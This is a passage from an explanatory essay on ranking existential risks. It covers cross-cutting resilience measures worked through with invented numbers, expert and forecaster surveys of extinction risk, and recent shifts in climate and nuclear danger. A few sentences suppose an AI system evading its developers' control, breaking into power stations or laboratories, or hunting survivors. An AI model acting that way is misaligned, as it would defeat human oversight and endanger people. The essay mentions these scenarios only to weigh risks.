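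They compare eight scenarios in this way, from asteroid impacts to AI weapons. Asteroids, enormous volcanic eruptions and nuclear wars could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Someone planning for only one of them might decide it was too improbable to justify research on foods that don't need sunlight. Planning for all three makes the research look more worthwhile, because the same foods could be useful after any of them.

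Avin and colleagues identify other needs common to several disasters, including limiting the spread of dangerous technologies and protecting essential computer systems from accidents and attacks. These measures could prevent or contain a disaster, so cross-cutting protection includes more than food and bunkers.

### Adding up a measure's effects

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that their model could cover several risks, but they don't say how to divide money among them. The calculation below is an extension that does not appear in their paper, and its figures are invented. It values a measure by multiplying each risk by the share of that risk the measure removes, then adding the results.

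| Risk | Chance of extinction | Share the measure removes | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1 |
| Pandemics | 1% | 20% | 0.2 |
| AI | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 4.2% | | 0.3 |

Cutting the AI risk by a tenth would also save 0.3 points. On these figures, a measure that does nothing against AI, the largest risk, is as valuable as a modest improvement in AI safety. Choosing between them would depend on cost and on how confident people were that each would work.

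The shares come from the three layers. A measure that halves *e* for nuclear war removes 50% of that risk. But shares from different measures don't add up. If disarmament had already halved the risk of nuclear war to 0.1%, the measure in the table would reduce it by only 0.05 points instead of 0.1. General protection is therefore most useful against dangers that people have failed to prevent.

A share can also be negative, because a measure against one risk may increase another. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024; first appeared in 2018) gives the example of surveillance using advanced AI. It could help governments find someone who was engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a dictator choose whom to repress, or upset nuclear deterrence by revealing where a country hides its weapons. If it removed 30% of the pandemic risk in the table, it would save 0.3 points.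 But if it also raised the nuclear risk by half and the AI risk by a twentieth, it would add back 0.25 points, leaving a benefit of 0.05.

A measure that affects many risks is not necessarily better, because it may increase some of them. Assessing it requires estimating whether it raises or lowers each risk, and by how much. People who promote a measure are more likely to have looked for the benefits than for the harms.

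### Protection against hazards nobody has foreseen

The table includes only risks that somebody has thought of. In *Existential Risks*, Jebari (2014) argues that it would be naive to assume existing lists are complete, and proposes measures against "black swan extinction events", which nobody foresees. The phrase adapts a term from the economist Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who thinks such surprises become more common as technology advances and the world becomes more connected.

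A recent warning about mirror bacteria strengthens this argument. These would be synthetic bacteria whose molecules were mirror images of those in existing life. In 2024, as ÓhÉigeartaigh recounts, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards making them. They argued that the bacteria would probably evade predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants. A government that had prepared only for known pathogens might have no plan for mirror bacteria, but food stores could still help if the bacteria destroyed crops.

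Jebari borrows two methods from engineers, who expect complex systems to fail in ways they can't predict. One is the safety factor. If engineers calculate that a bridge can carry 100 tons, they might limit it to 50, or even 10, in case something they didn't foresee has weakened it. Jebari thinks humanity's large population and wide distribution work in a similar way, because few disasters could reach everyone.

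The other method is to build several barriers, each able to prevent failure on its own. A medieval fortress, for example, had a moat, high walls and soldiers with boiling oil, and some had a secret way out. The barriers should also differ from each other, so that whatever defeats one is less likely to defeat the next. Jebari proposes an underground refuge that is always occupied, so that some people are already inside when an unexpected disaster strikes.

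Diversity can protect against unknown threats too, but it often looks wasteful until something goes wrong. Farmers tend to buy similar animals because they prefer ones that grow fast and produce tender meat, so a new disease could kill a large proportion of them. Jebari argues that people should preserve many kinds of diversity because they can't know in advance which kind they will need.

This is a good argument for keeping some general protection, but not for any particular amount. Someone could add a row for unforeseen hazards to the table, with a risk of 1% and a share of 20%, and raise the measure's value from 0.3 to 0.5 points. Nobody can check either number, so people could justify almost any expense by assuming higher ones.

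Resilience has an advantage against unforeseen hazards because they might still do harm in a familiar way, by spoiling harvests or spreading from person to person. Prevention can also help if researchers discover the hazard in time, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend regular searches for new risks.

### Measures that depend less on a disputed ranking

People who disagree about which hazard is largest may still agree on a measure that works against several. The next table gives three invented sets of estimates. The general measure, from the previous table, removes half the nuclear risk, a fifth of the pandemic risk and none of the AI risk. The specialised measure removes a tenth of the AI risk and nothing else.

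| Forecaster | Nuclear war | Pandemics | AI | Points saved by the general measure | Points saved by the specialised measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 1% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| Chloe | 0.2% | 1% | 20% | 0.3 | 2 |

The general measure saves between 0.3 and 0.7 points, so it is useful whichever forecaster is right. The specialised measure could save a hundred times as much on Chloe's estimates as on Ben's. A government that distrusted all three forecasters might prefer the general measure because the money spent on it would be less likely to be wasted.

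Jebari compares this approach with robust decision making, which favours options that limit harm across a wide range of possibilities instead of ones that do best if events go as expected. In a related criticism, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that a leading approach to existential risk relies on simplistic models of separate threats, and on expected value (the average of possible results, weighted by probability) even when those probabilities are deeply uncertain.

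But uncertainty can also be a reason to choose the specialised measure. If the government thought Ana was 90% likely to be right and Chloe 10%, it would expect the specialised measure to save 0.47 points on average, against 0.3 for the general one. The specialised measure has the higher average because of the small chance that AI is extremely dangerous. The government's choice then depends on whether it wants the largest average benefit or a reasonable benefit whoever turns out to be right, and it can't decide that with better estimates alone.

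The general measure also does reasonably well in the table partly because all three forecasters give pandemics a 1% risk. If a fourth forecaster put both nuclear war and pandemics close to zero, the measure would save almost nothing by that forecaster's estimates. A cross-cutting measure can be useful whichever of the risks it covers is largest, but it does little if all of them are small.

### Catastrophes that arise from weaknesses in society

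A society can be so fragile that an ordinary shock does extraordinary damage. According to Jehn and colleagues, early research on existential risk mostly studied large hazards one at a time, and critics have since called for more attention to the condition of the society that a hazard strikes. Disaster researchers already work this way. Liu and colleagues adapt their formula:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

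The hazard is the outside danger, vulnerability is a weakness in the society, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake is a hazard. A town is vulnerable if its buildings would fall down, and exposed if it stands in an earthquake zone. Because the factors are multiplied, strengthening the buildings can reduce the risk even if nobody can stop the earthquake. Liu and colleagues don't put numbers on the factors, so people can use the formula to look for places to intervene, but not to calculate how much good an intervention would do.

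They sort vulnerabilities partly by how people are responsible for them:

- Some come from a failure to act. No country has a working defence against asteroids, and governments have invested too little in foods that people could produce during a volcanic winter.
- Others are side effects of things that people do for good reasons. Farmers around the world grow the same few staple crops, which makes the food supply more vulnerable to an engineered crop disease.
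- Governments keep some vulnerabilities on purpose. A nuclear power may stay ready to launch as soon as it detects an attack, because this strengthens deterrence, although a false alarm could then start a war.

A fourth type, such as the need for food and air, comes with being human, and laws can do little about it. The others are choices, but people often have reasons for them besides survival. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans on a site that remained unsafe. Its residents had reasons to return, and people who keep more dangerous arrangements in place may have reasons too.

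Liu and colleagues argue that removing one hazard after another could give people a false sense of safety. Humanity might prevent a nuclear war and stop a pandemic, then succumb decades later to social strife or ecosystem collapse. They call such slow disasters "boring apocalypses". They draw on studies of past civilisations, some of which fell after small shocks because they were already weak. Today's societies are connected, as those were not, so a failure in one could spread to the rest.

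Dependence on modern systems could also make old hazards more dangerous. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year. The researcher Seth Baum has cautioned that the estimate overlooks how fragile modern civilisation may be. A volcanic eruption that Stone Age hunters survived might do more damage to people who depend on power grids and imported grain, although there are also far more people today, and they have better tools for coping.

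These arguments support work on vulnerability more strongly for avoiding global catastrophes than for avoiding extinction. Many people usually survive the fall of a civilisation, and past collapses can't show that a connected world would never recover. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds that pollution, soil loss and resource exhaustion could make civilisation much less resilient, but considers it implausible that they would lead directly to extinction. Vulnerability therefore probably matters most in combination with a large hazard.

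Attempts to reduce vulnerability can also cause new problems, which Liu and colleagues compare to an illness caused by a doctor's treatment. Closer cooperation between countries might help them respond to a pandemic, but it could also make them depend on the same systems. Liu and colleagues also accept that some hazards would be too powerful for a stronger society to make any difference. Only prevention would help against a physics experiment that could make the whole region around the Earth uninhabitable.

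### The objection that general measures may miss the largest risk

A measure can protect against many risks and still do nothing about the one most likely to cause extinction. If AI accounts for 3 of the 4.2 points in the first table of risks, even a perfect defence against nuclear war and pandemics would remove only 1.2 points, the same as cutting the AI risk by 40%. Avin and colleagues accept that a measure's relevance to several risks doesn't by itself give it higher priority, because probability, effectiveness and cost also matter.

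Ordinary resilience also seems weakest against AI, since a hostile system could search for survivors and their food stores. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes loss of control over a superhuman AI system as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction.

The model leaves out some of the danger from AI, because *p* measures only the chance of extinction. A permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone had enough to eat. Reserves would not prevent it, and they might help a dictator who controlled them stay in power.

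Supporters of general measures can reply that the share for AI need not be zero. Many measures act before a disaster becomes global. If an AI system needed to break into power stations or laboratories to carry out an attack, better computer security could slow it down. Early detection of new diseases would help if the system used a pathogen. Agreements between governments might reduce the pressure to build dangerous systems quickly, if anyone can make such agreements work.

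The AI risk in the example is so large that reducing it even slightly would matter. If a measure removed 5% of the AI risk on top of what it removes from the other two, the total reduction would rise from 0.3 points to 0.45. Better computer security might have an effect of that size, but it is much harder to see how a food store could.

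## How expert rankings have changed, and how far the estimates can be trusted

The value of a food stockpile relative to AI safety work depends partly on the size of the AI risk. Nobody can measure that risk, so people who rank existential risks use experts' estimates. AI has been at or near the top of the best-known rankings since 2008, but estimates of the risk it poses differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

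### What specialists feared before they used numbers

In 1945, just before the first nuclear bomb test, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Hans Bethe had already calculated that this was almost certainly impossible, as Hindustan Times' *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts.

Nuclear war was the main fear for decades afterwards. Atomic scientists, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament all warned about it. Climate change later became a second global worry.

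In the early 2000s, some researchers turned to technologies that nobody had built yet. The astronomer Martin Rees pointed out that for most of history the worst disasters had been natural, but people had caused the worst ones of the twentieth century. Bostrom worried about advanced biotechnology, machine intelligence and molecular nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule.

These warnings show what specialists worried about, but not how probable they thought it was. One early number comes from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. It assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, which adds up to about 9.5% over a century. This figure did not come from a survey, and was used to set how much weight future people received in the review's calculations.

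### Three sets of estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), asked people at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses about several kinds of disaster. Toby Ord published his own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared experts with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-range forecasting questions.

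The figures from the survey and the tournament are medians, so half the respondents gave a higher answer and half a lower one.

| Source | Date | Respondents | Question | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | People at a conference on global catastrophic risks | Human extinction before 2100 | AI 5%, nanotechnology weapons 5%, engineered pandemic 2%, nuclear war 1%, all causes 19% |
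| Ord | 2020 | Ord alone | Existential catastrophe in the next 100 years | AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, nuclear war 1 in 1,000, climate change 1 in 1,000 |
| Tournament, experts | 2022 | 80 specialists | Extinction by 2100, with at most 5,000 survivors | AI 3% (AI experts only), all causes 6% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | 89 generalists | Extinction by 2100, with at most 5,000 survivors | AI 0.38%, all causes 1% |

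AI's lead over nuclear war is much larger in Ord's estimates than in the earlier survey. The people surveyed at the conference thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, whereas Ord thought it was a hundred times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. But the estimates came from different people, so they don't show that anyone changed their mind. As late as 2017, Oxford researchers who had interviewed specialists in several fields named pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear war among the most pressing existential risks.

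Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI for first place in 2008 but aren't among the later estimates in the table. Nobody has built the machines that people at the conference feared. A hypothetical technology can top an expert ranking and then drop out of the discussion, which is a reason for caution about any ranking that depends on future inventions.

### How the order changes with the size of the disaster

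Sandberg and Bostrom asked about three levels of harm, and the risks rank differently at each level. The table gives the median estimate of the chance of each disaster before 2100.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
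| AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The respondents rated AI the least likely of the five to kill a million people, but tied for the most likely to kill everyone. They gave AI the same probability of killing a billion people as of causing extinction, as if any AI disaster that large would leave no survivors. For nuclear war, they put the chance of extinction at a tenth of the chance of a billion deaths, and for natural pandemics at a hundredth. These comparisons are rough, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

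Someone who wanted to prevent the next disaster with a million deaths could use this survey to justify putting natural pandemics first, while someone concerned only with extinction could use answers from the same respondents to justify putting AI first.

The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some respondents may have meant a blank as zero. If so, the medians are too high. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention two biases that could distort the answers. People tend to give a higher total when a question splits a danger into several parts, and they overestimate dangers that come to mind easily.

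The list of hazards also affected the results. It omitted climate change, but several respondents added climate disasters, and others added a totalitarian world government. Bostrom, who organised the conference, gave a different emphasis in EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, where he placed nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and social collapse high among the catastrophes that could come in the near to medium term.

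### The 2022 tournament

The tournament's organisers tried to correct some of these weaknesses by making participants explain and defend their estimates. The organisers included Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast* breaks down the experts by field. It counts 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate change and 15 in extinction risks generally. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, the reverse of the numbers in the table above, but Vox's breakdown adds up to 80 experts.)

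The tournament had four stages:

- Participants made forecasts alone, for 2024, 2030, 2050 and 2100.
- They joined teams made up entirely of experts or entirely of superforecasters, saw each other's forecasts and commented on them. The best comments won prizes of $1,000.
- Experts and superforecasters then worked together in mixed teams, which wrote up the reasons for their forecasts.
- Each team read another team's explanation and could revise its forecasts again.

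The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that killed at least 10% of the world's people, or about 800 million, within five years. Experts put the chance of one by 2100 at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 9%. The gap was proportionally wider for AI. Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?* gives the medians for a catastrophe caused by AI as 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters.

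Dividing each group's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from AI gives 25% for the AI experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Both groups therefore seem to think that an AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would have roughly a one in five chance of killing nearly everyone. They disagree much more about whether such a disaster will happen. In the three-layer model, their dispute is mostly about prevention and response, and only slightly about resilience. This is another rough calculation with medians, but the difference is probably too large to be an accident of the method.

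Optimism can't fully explain why superforecasters' estimates differ from the experts', because superforecasters were more pessimistic about natural pandemics, according to Hindustan Times. They may give more weight to precedent, which exists for pandemics but not for an AI takeover.

### Why months of debate changed so little

Experts and superforecasters in the tournament had months to study each other's arguments, but neither group moved far towards the other on AI. If they had disagreed only because they knew different things, sharing information should have brought them closer. This suggests a deeper disagreement, perhaps about what kind of evidence should count.

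Incentives to forecast accurately may also have been too weak. A prize for a good comment rewards someone for being persuasive or informative, which doesn't require an accurate forecast for 2100. A prize for correctly predicting human extinction wouldn't help either, because nobody would be alive to receive it.

The institute tried again with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. According to its summary on the EA Forum, the concerned participants, all experts, gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. These figures don't represent all experts or all superforecasters, because the organisers looked for people who disagreed.

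The participants worked together to find questions that the world would answer by 2030 and that would change their minds about 2100. Such a question is useful only if the two sides would react to the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they ask whether an AI system will evade its developers' control by 2030:

- A concerned forecaster starts at 20% and thinks the event has a 25% chance of happening. If it happens, she will raise her estimate to 35%. If it doesn't, she will lower it to 15%.
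- A sceptic starts at 0.12% and thinks the event has a 5% chance of happening. If it happens, he will raise his estimate to 1%. If it doesn't, he will lower it to about 0.07%.

Both forecasters are consistent, because each one's present estimate equals the probability-weighted average of their possible future estimates. But neither answer would bring them close to agreement. If the system evaded control, the gap between their estimates would grow from about 20 percentage points to 34, although her estimate would be 35 times his instead of 167 times. A dramatic event could make both more worried and still leave them recommending different budgets.

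### What the short-range forecasts can show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall. That weakens one reason for trusting the superforecasters more than the experts about 2100, since superforecasters earned their reputation by doing well on questions like these.

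Their record on AI was worse. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters more so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models did much better than the forecasters expected on tests of competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and understanding of long texts.

How much this should raise a superforecaster's estimate of extinction depends on why the estimate was low. A forecaster who gave AI a 0.38% chance of killing everyone because capable systems seemed far away should now raise that estimate. One who expected rapid progress but thought people would keep control has much less reason to do so, because a mathematics test can't show whether a system would obey its developers. The results therefore support the experts over the superforecasters on the speed of AI progress, but they don't confirm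 the experts' 3% estimate of extinction.

The absence of a catastrophe since 2022 is almost no evidence for either group's forecast. If the risk were the same every year, the experts' 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would imply a 98.9% chance of avoiding one in the first four years, and the superforecasters' 9% would imply 99.5%. The chances of avoiding one until 2050 would be about 92% and 97%. If none had happened by then, someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right would be only about 51% confident in the superforecasters.

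Nobody yet knows whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over 75. According to Big Think, the tournament was meant to start collecting the predictions needed to find out, not to decide which group to trust.

### Whether the Lancet Commission used the 2022 estimates

There isn't enough evidence to say that the Lancet Commission took its AI probabilities from the tournament. If it did, its 2026 findings rely on estimates made before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. CNN reports wide disagreement among the Commission's forecasters. That would fit the tournament, where the medians for an AI catastrophe differed by a factor of more than five, but it would also fit a new survey.

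The Commission's score for AI could depend heavily on which estimates it used. In the earlier invented example, a disaster with a 3% chance of happening scored 9.6 billion. With the superforecasters' 0.38% instead, the score would be about 1.2 billion. If the Commission's real calculation is similarly sensitive, readers need to know who gave the probabilities it used, and when.

In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asks a newer panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people, both from any cause and from AI directly. The threshold is nearly the same as in 2022, so a comparison could help show whether opinions have changed since then, provided that the two sets of respondents are similar.

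### The MIT study and its much lower threshold

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts who assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks a more than 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. This makes the tournament's 3% for the whole century look very low at first sight.

The two figures measure different things. A catastrophe in the MIT study means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as severe damage to democracy. A cyberattack that cost banks more than $100 billion would count, even if it killed no one. COVID-19 far exceeded both of those thresholds, with about twenty times as many deaths and about a hundred times as much economic damage. But it killed only about 0.25% of the world's people, which is far short of the tournament's threshold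 for a catastrophe, let alone extinction.

The researchers, from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method. Experts gave anonymous ratings, saw each other's reasoning and then revised their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel came from 37 countries and completed three rounds in late 2025. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, though it can't correct a mistake that most of the panel share.

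The experts considered two futures, which MIT Sloan describes as "business as usual", with no additional intervention, and "pragmatic mitigations", with reasonable and cost-effective interventions. Even with mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Unemployment could easily cost $100 billion without endangering humanity's survival, so it is on the list because the threshold is low.

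The estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 stayed above 5% for each of the 24 risks, even with mitigations. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 70%. The true figure would be lower because the risks overlap. For example, a single cyberattack might also spread false information and help someone seize power.

The study is more useful for comparing risks within AI. The researchers asked each expert for their top three concerns. Only 26.8% named the most common one, weapons and cyberattacks, while 23.5% named the centralisation of power and 22.1% named disinformation. People who agree that AI should come first may therefore want to spend money on very different problems.

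IDM notes that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is a good reason for governments to act on AI, whether or not it threatens human survival. But the panel rated only AI risks, so its answers can't show whether AI deserves more effort than nuclear war or pandemics.

### Who answers, and what they count

People who already worry about a risk are more likely to become experts on it. Those at the Oxford conference had chosen to spend several days on global catastrophes, and someone who thought the subject absurd probably wouldn't have attended. The tournament recruited a wider range of people, but 40% of its experts specialised in AI. A group with more climate scientists might have given a different median for all causes.

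Some people who are worried about these risks became worried because of what they learned, so removing them from a survey wouldn't make it neutral. Superforecasters are a useful comparison, since they did not choose their work because of these risks. But they may miss technical evidence that a specialist would notice, as their forecasts of AI progress suggest.

The groups aren't fully independent either. Ord worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, and many specialists have read both. If Ord's estimate influenced the AI experts who answered in 2022, their agreement that AI is dangerous is weaker evidence than if they had reached that view separately.

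Different definitions can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 3% chance of causing human extinction and a separate 7% chance of creating a permanent dictatorship. She would answer 3% in the tournament, which asked about extinction, but 10% if asked about existential catastrophe as Ord defined it. The AI experts in the tournament did answer 3%, and Ord's estimate was 10%. Definitions can't explain every difference, since the AI experts and superforecasters answered the same question and still differed by a factor of eight.

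The lack of a track record is harder to fix. Researchers can test an ordinary forecaster by collecting a hundred events to which she gave a 10% chance and checking whether about ten of them happened. They can't do that with human extinction. Respondents to the 2008 survey gave a 60% chance to a natural pandemic killing at least a million people. COVID-19 has since killed far more than that, so if the virus came from nature, the event they forecast has happened. But one event can't show whether 60% was the right number, and it doesn't test their 0.05% estimate for extinction.

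Normal scoring methods would even favour people who ignored the danger. The Brier score, a common one, takes the probability someone gave, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. Lower scores are better. If AI hasn't killed everyone by 2100, a forecast of 3% will score 0.0009, one of 0.38% will score about 0.00001, and a forecast of zero will score best. The higher forecast will score better only if the catastrophe happens, which would leave almost nobody to calculate the scores.

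Some estimates are still better than others. An estimate is more convincing if its author divides the disaster into steps, gives reasons for each and says what evidence would change the result. But a precise figure such as 0.38% is the middle of a range of opinions, and its two decimal places don't indicate how accurate it is.

### Which parts of the order hold across groups

AI ranks near the top whichever group answers. It ties for first as a cause of extinction in the 2008 survey and comes first in Ord's estimates. In the tournament, both experts and superforecasters were much more worried about AI and nuclear war than about anything else, according to Hindustan Times. The superforecasters' agreement is particularly useful evidence because they doubted the experts' figures for AI but still ranked it above most other hazards.

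The groups also agree that humanity's own technologies are more dangerous than nature. In 2008, respondents thought an engineered pandemic was 40 times as likely as a natural one to cause extinction, but only half as likely to kill a million people. Tournament participants gave priority to AI and nuclear war, which is consistent with this view. ÓhÉigeartaigh's estimate of the risk from natural hazards, based on humanity's long survival rather than a survey, also supports it.

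The order of nuclear war and engineered pandemics is much less certain. The 2008 respondents thought the two were equally likely to kill a billion people, but that the pandemic was twice as likely to kill everyone. Ord put the pandemic risk more than 30 times higher than the nuclear risk. Tournament participants worried more about nuclear war, but that comparison covers worry in general, not just the chance of extinction. These surveys give a government little reason to put either risk far ahead of the other.

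Experts usually rank climate change below AI as a direct cause of existential catastrophe, but there is less evidence for this than there appears to be. The 2008 survey didn't ask about climate change, and Ord gave it the same probability as nuclear war. None of these figures measures how much warming might increase the other risks.

People who agree on the order of the risks can still disagree about how to divide a budget. A measure that removed a tenth of the AI risk would lower total risk by 1 percentage point on Ord's estimate, 0.3 on the AI experts' and 0.038 on the superforecasters'. The general measure in the earlier example lowered it by 0.3 points, so Ord would find it much worse than the AI measure, and the AI experts would find the two equally good. Superforecasters might prefer the general measure, but they would also have to estimate its benefit at less than 0.3 points, because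 the example's figures for nuclear war and pandemics add up to 1.2%, more than the 1% chance that superforecasters give to extinction from all causes.

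## Whether attention has followed changes in the danger

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* describe the world as it was around 2019. Since then, COVID-19 has spread around the world, Russia has invaded Ukraine, and ChatGPT has made AI a subject of everyday conversation. People's worries have also changed, but not always in the same direction as the danger.

Ord reviewed these changes in *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk. He concluded that the existential risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. The risks from pandemics and AI had changed in many ways, both good and bad, and he saw no clear overall direction. He gave no new probabilities because he had rounded the old ones heavily and thought none had changed very much.

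### Changes in the world and changes in knowledge

An estimate can change because the world has changed or because people have learned more about it. A homeowner is safer if she removes asbestos from her roof. If a surveyor tells her instead that the roof never contained any, she can stop worrying, but she is no safer than before. Ord distinguishes in the same way between cutting emissions, which reduces the danger from climate change, and better research, which can show that the danger was always smaller than people feared.

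Both are good reasons to give a risk less attention. But people can also lose interest because something else is in the news, or because a large donor has changed its priorities.

Attention can also change the danger. If public concern leads governments to cut emissions, the risk from climate change may shrink. Someone who looked only at the smaller risk might wrongly conclude that the concern had been a mistake.

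### Climate change

The harm from climate change depends on how much carbon people emit, how much warming that carbon causes, and how much damage the warming does. Ord's estimate fell because of news about emissions and warming.

Climate scientists have used four standard emission paths for the rest of the century. Many of the most alarming predictions assume the highest one, RCP 8.5. Ord says the world is clearly not on that path and is heading somewhere between the two lowest. Emissions cuts have been slower than many people hoped, but avoiding the highest path still lowers existential risk, because much of that risk came from the worst cases.

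He credits this to people's efforts to cut emissions. But he also says that the four paths were somewhat arbitrary choices, and if the world was never likely to follow RCP 8.5, part of the fall in risk came from dropping a bad assumption.

The amount of warming depends on climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. Without feedbacks, it would be about 1.2°C, but changes in clouds and water vapour make it higher and much harder to estimate. For about 40 years, the likely range was 1.5°C to 4.5°C. "Likely" meant a two-thirds chance, which left about a one in six chance that sensitivity was above 4.5°C.

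In its latest assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity to between 2.5°C and 4°C, and gave a 95% chance that it is below 5°C. Read in the same way, these figures imply about a one in six chance that sensitivity is above 4°C and a one in twenty chance that it is above 5°C. The chance that it exceeds 4.5°C is between those two, so it is lower than before but far from zero.

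Later events give some reason to doubt that the risk is still falling. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), carbon dioxide has reached 150% of its pre-industrial level, and 2024 was the warmest year in a 175-year record, with 2025 close behind. The US government has dismantled many of its climate policies, and none of the last three UN climate summits emphasised phasing out fossil fuels.

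The change in policy is more important evidence than the record temperatures, because it could push emissions onto a higher path. Scientists would expect record temperatures on any path where carbon dioxide keeps rising, and two hot years can't show that the climate is more sensitive than the Panel thinks.

The warming from carbon dioxide depends on climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of its concentration. Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, so a 50% increase eventually produces nearly 60% as much as a full doubling. If carbon dioxide stayed at today's level, it would eventually cause about 1.5°C of warming with a sensitivity of 2.5°C, and about 2.9°C with a sensitivity of 5°C.

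*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), RAND's study of six hazards for the US government, also rates extreme warming as unlikely, with a less than 1% chance that warming will exceed 4°C.

### Nuclear war

When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, he had to remind readers that nuclear war could still happen. A war between great powers in the 2020s seemed "almost unthinkable" to him. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, and some people in the West called for a no-fly zone, which could have put American and Russian forces in direct combat. Ord never considered the crisis as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis. By 2024 the tension had eased, but he thought the situation was still markedly worse than anyone had expected.

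Two more conflicts involving nuclear powers followed in 2025. In May, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's weapons. SIPRI adds that both countries took steps to avoid escalation. In June, Israel and the United States bombed nuclear facilities in Iran. The Bulletin's board says it is still unclear whether the bombing set back Iran's nuclear ambitions or persuaded the country to pursue a weapon in secret.

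New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that the two largest arsenals now have no binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years.

New START had already lost much of its practical value before its legal limits expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped exchanging data, though both Russia and the United States said they were keeping to the limits.

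People disagree about whether the promise was worth keeping. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), the US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno argues that extending the treaty would not have helped anyone, because it ignored China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. Lynn Rusten, a former American arms control official, replies that the treaty's end removed a foundation for further agreements.

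Nobody has replaced the treaty. President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump ignored the offer and asked for a treaty that included China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two governments did restore a high-level military link that they had suspended in 2021, and their negotiators agreed that talks should begin soon. Nearly eight months later, the Kremlin was complaining that the talks hadn't begun, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

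On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and President Xi of China jointly declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no talks on reducing weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused to join three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. SIPRI estimates it at about 620 warheads and says it is growing faster than any other. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States.

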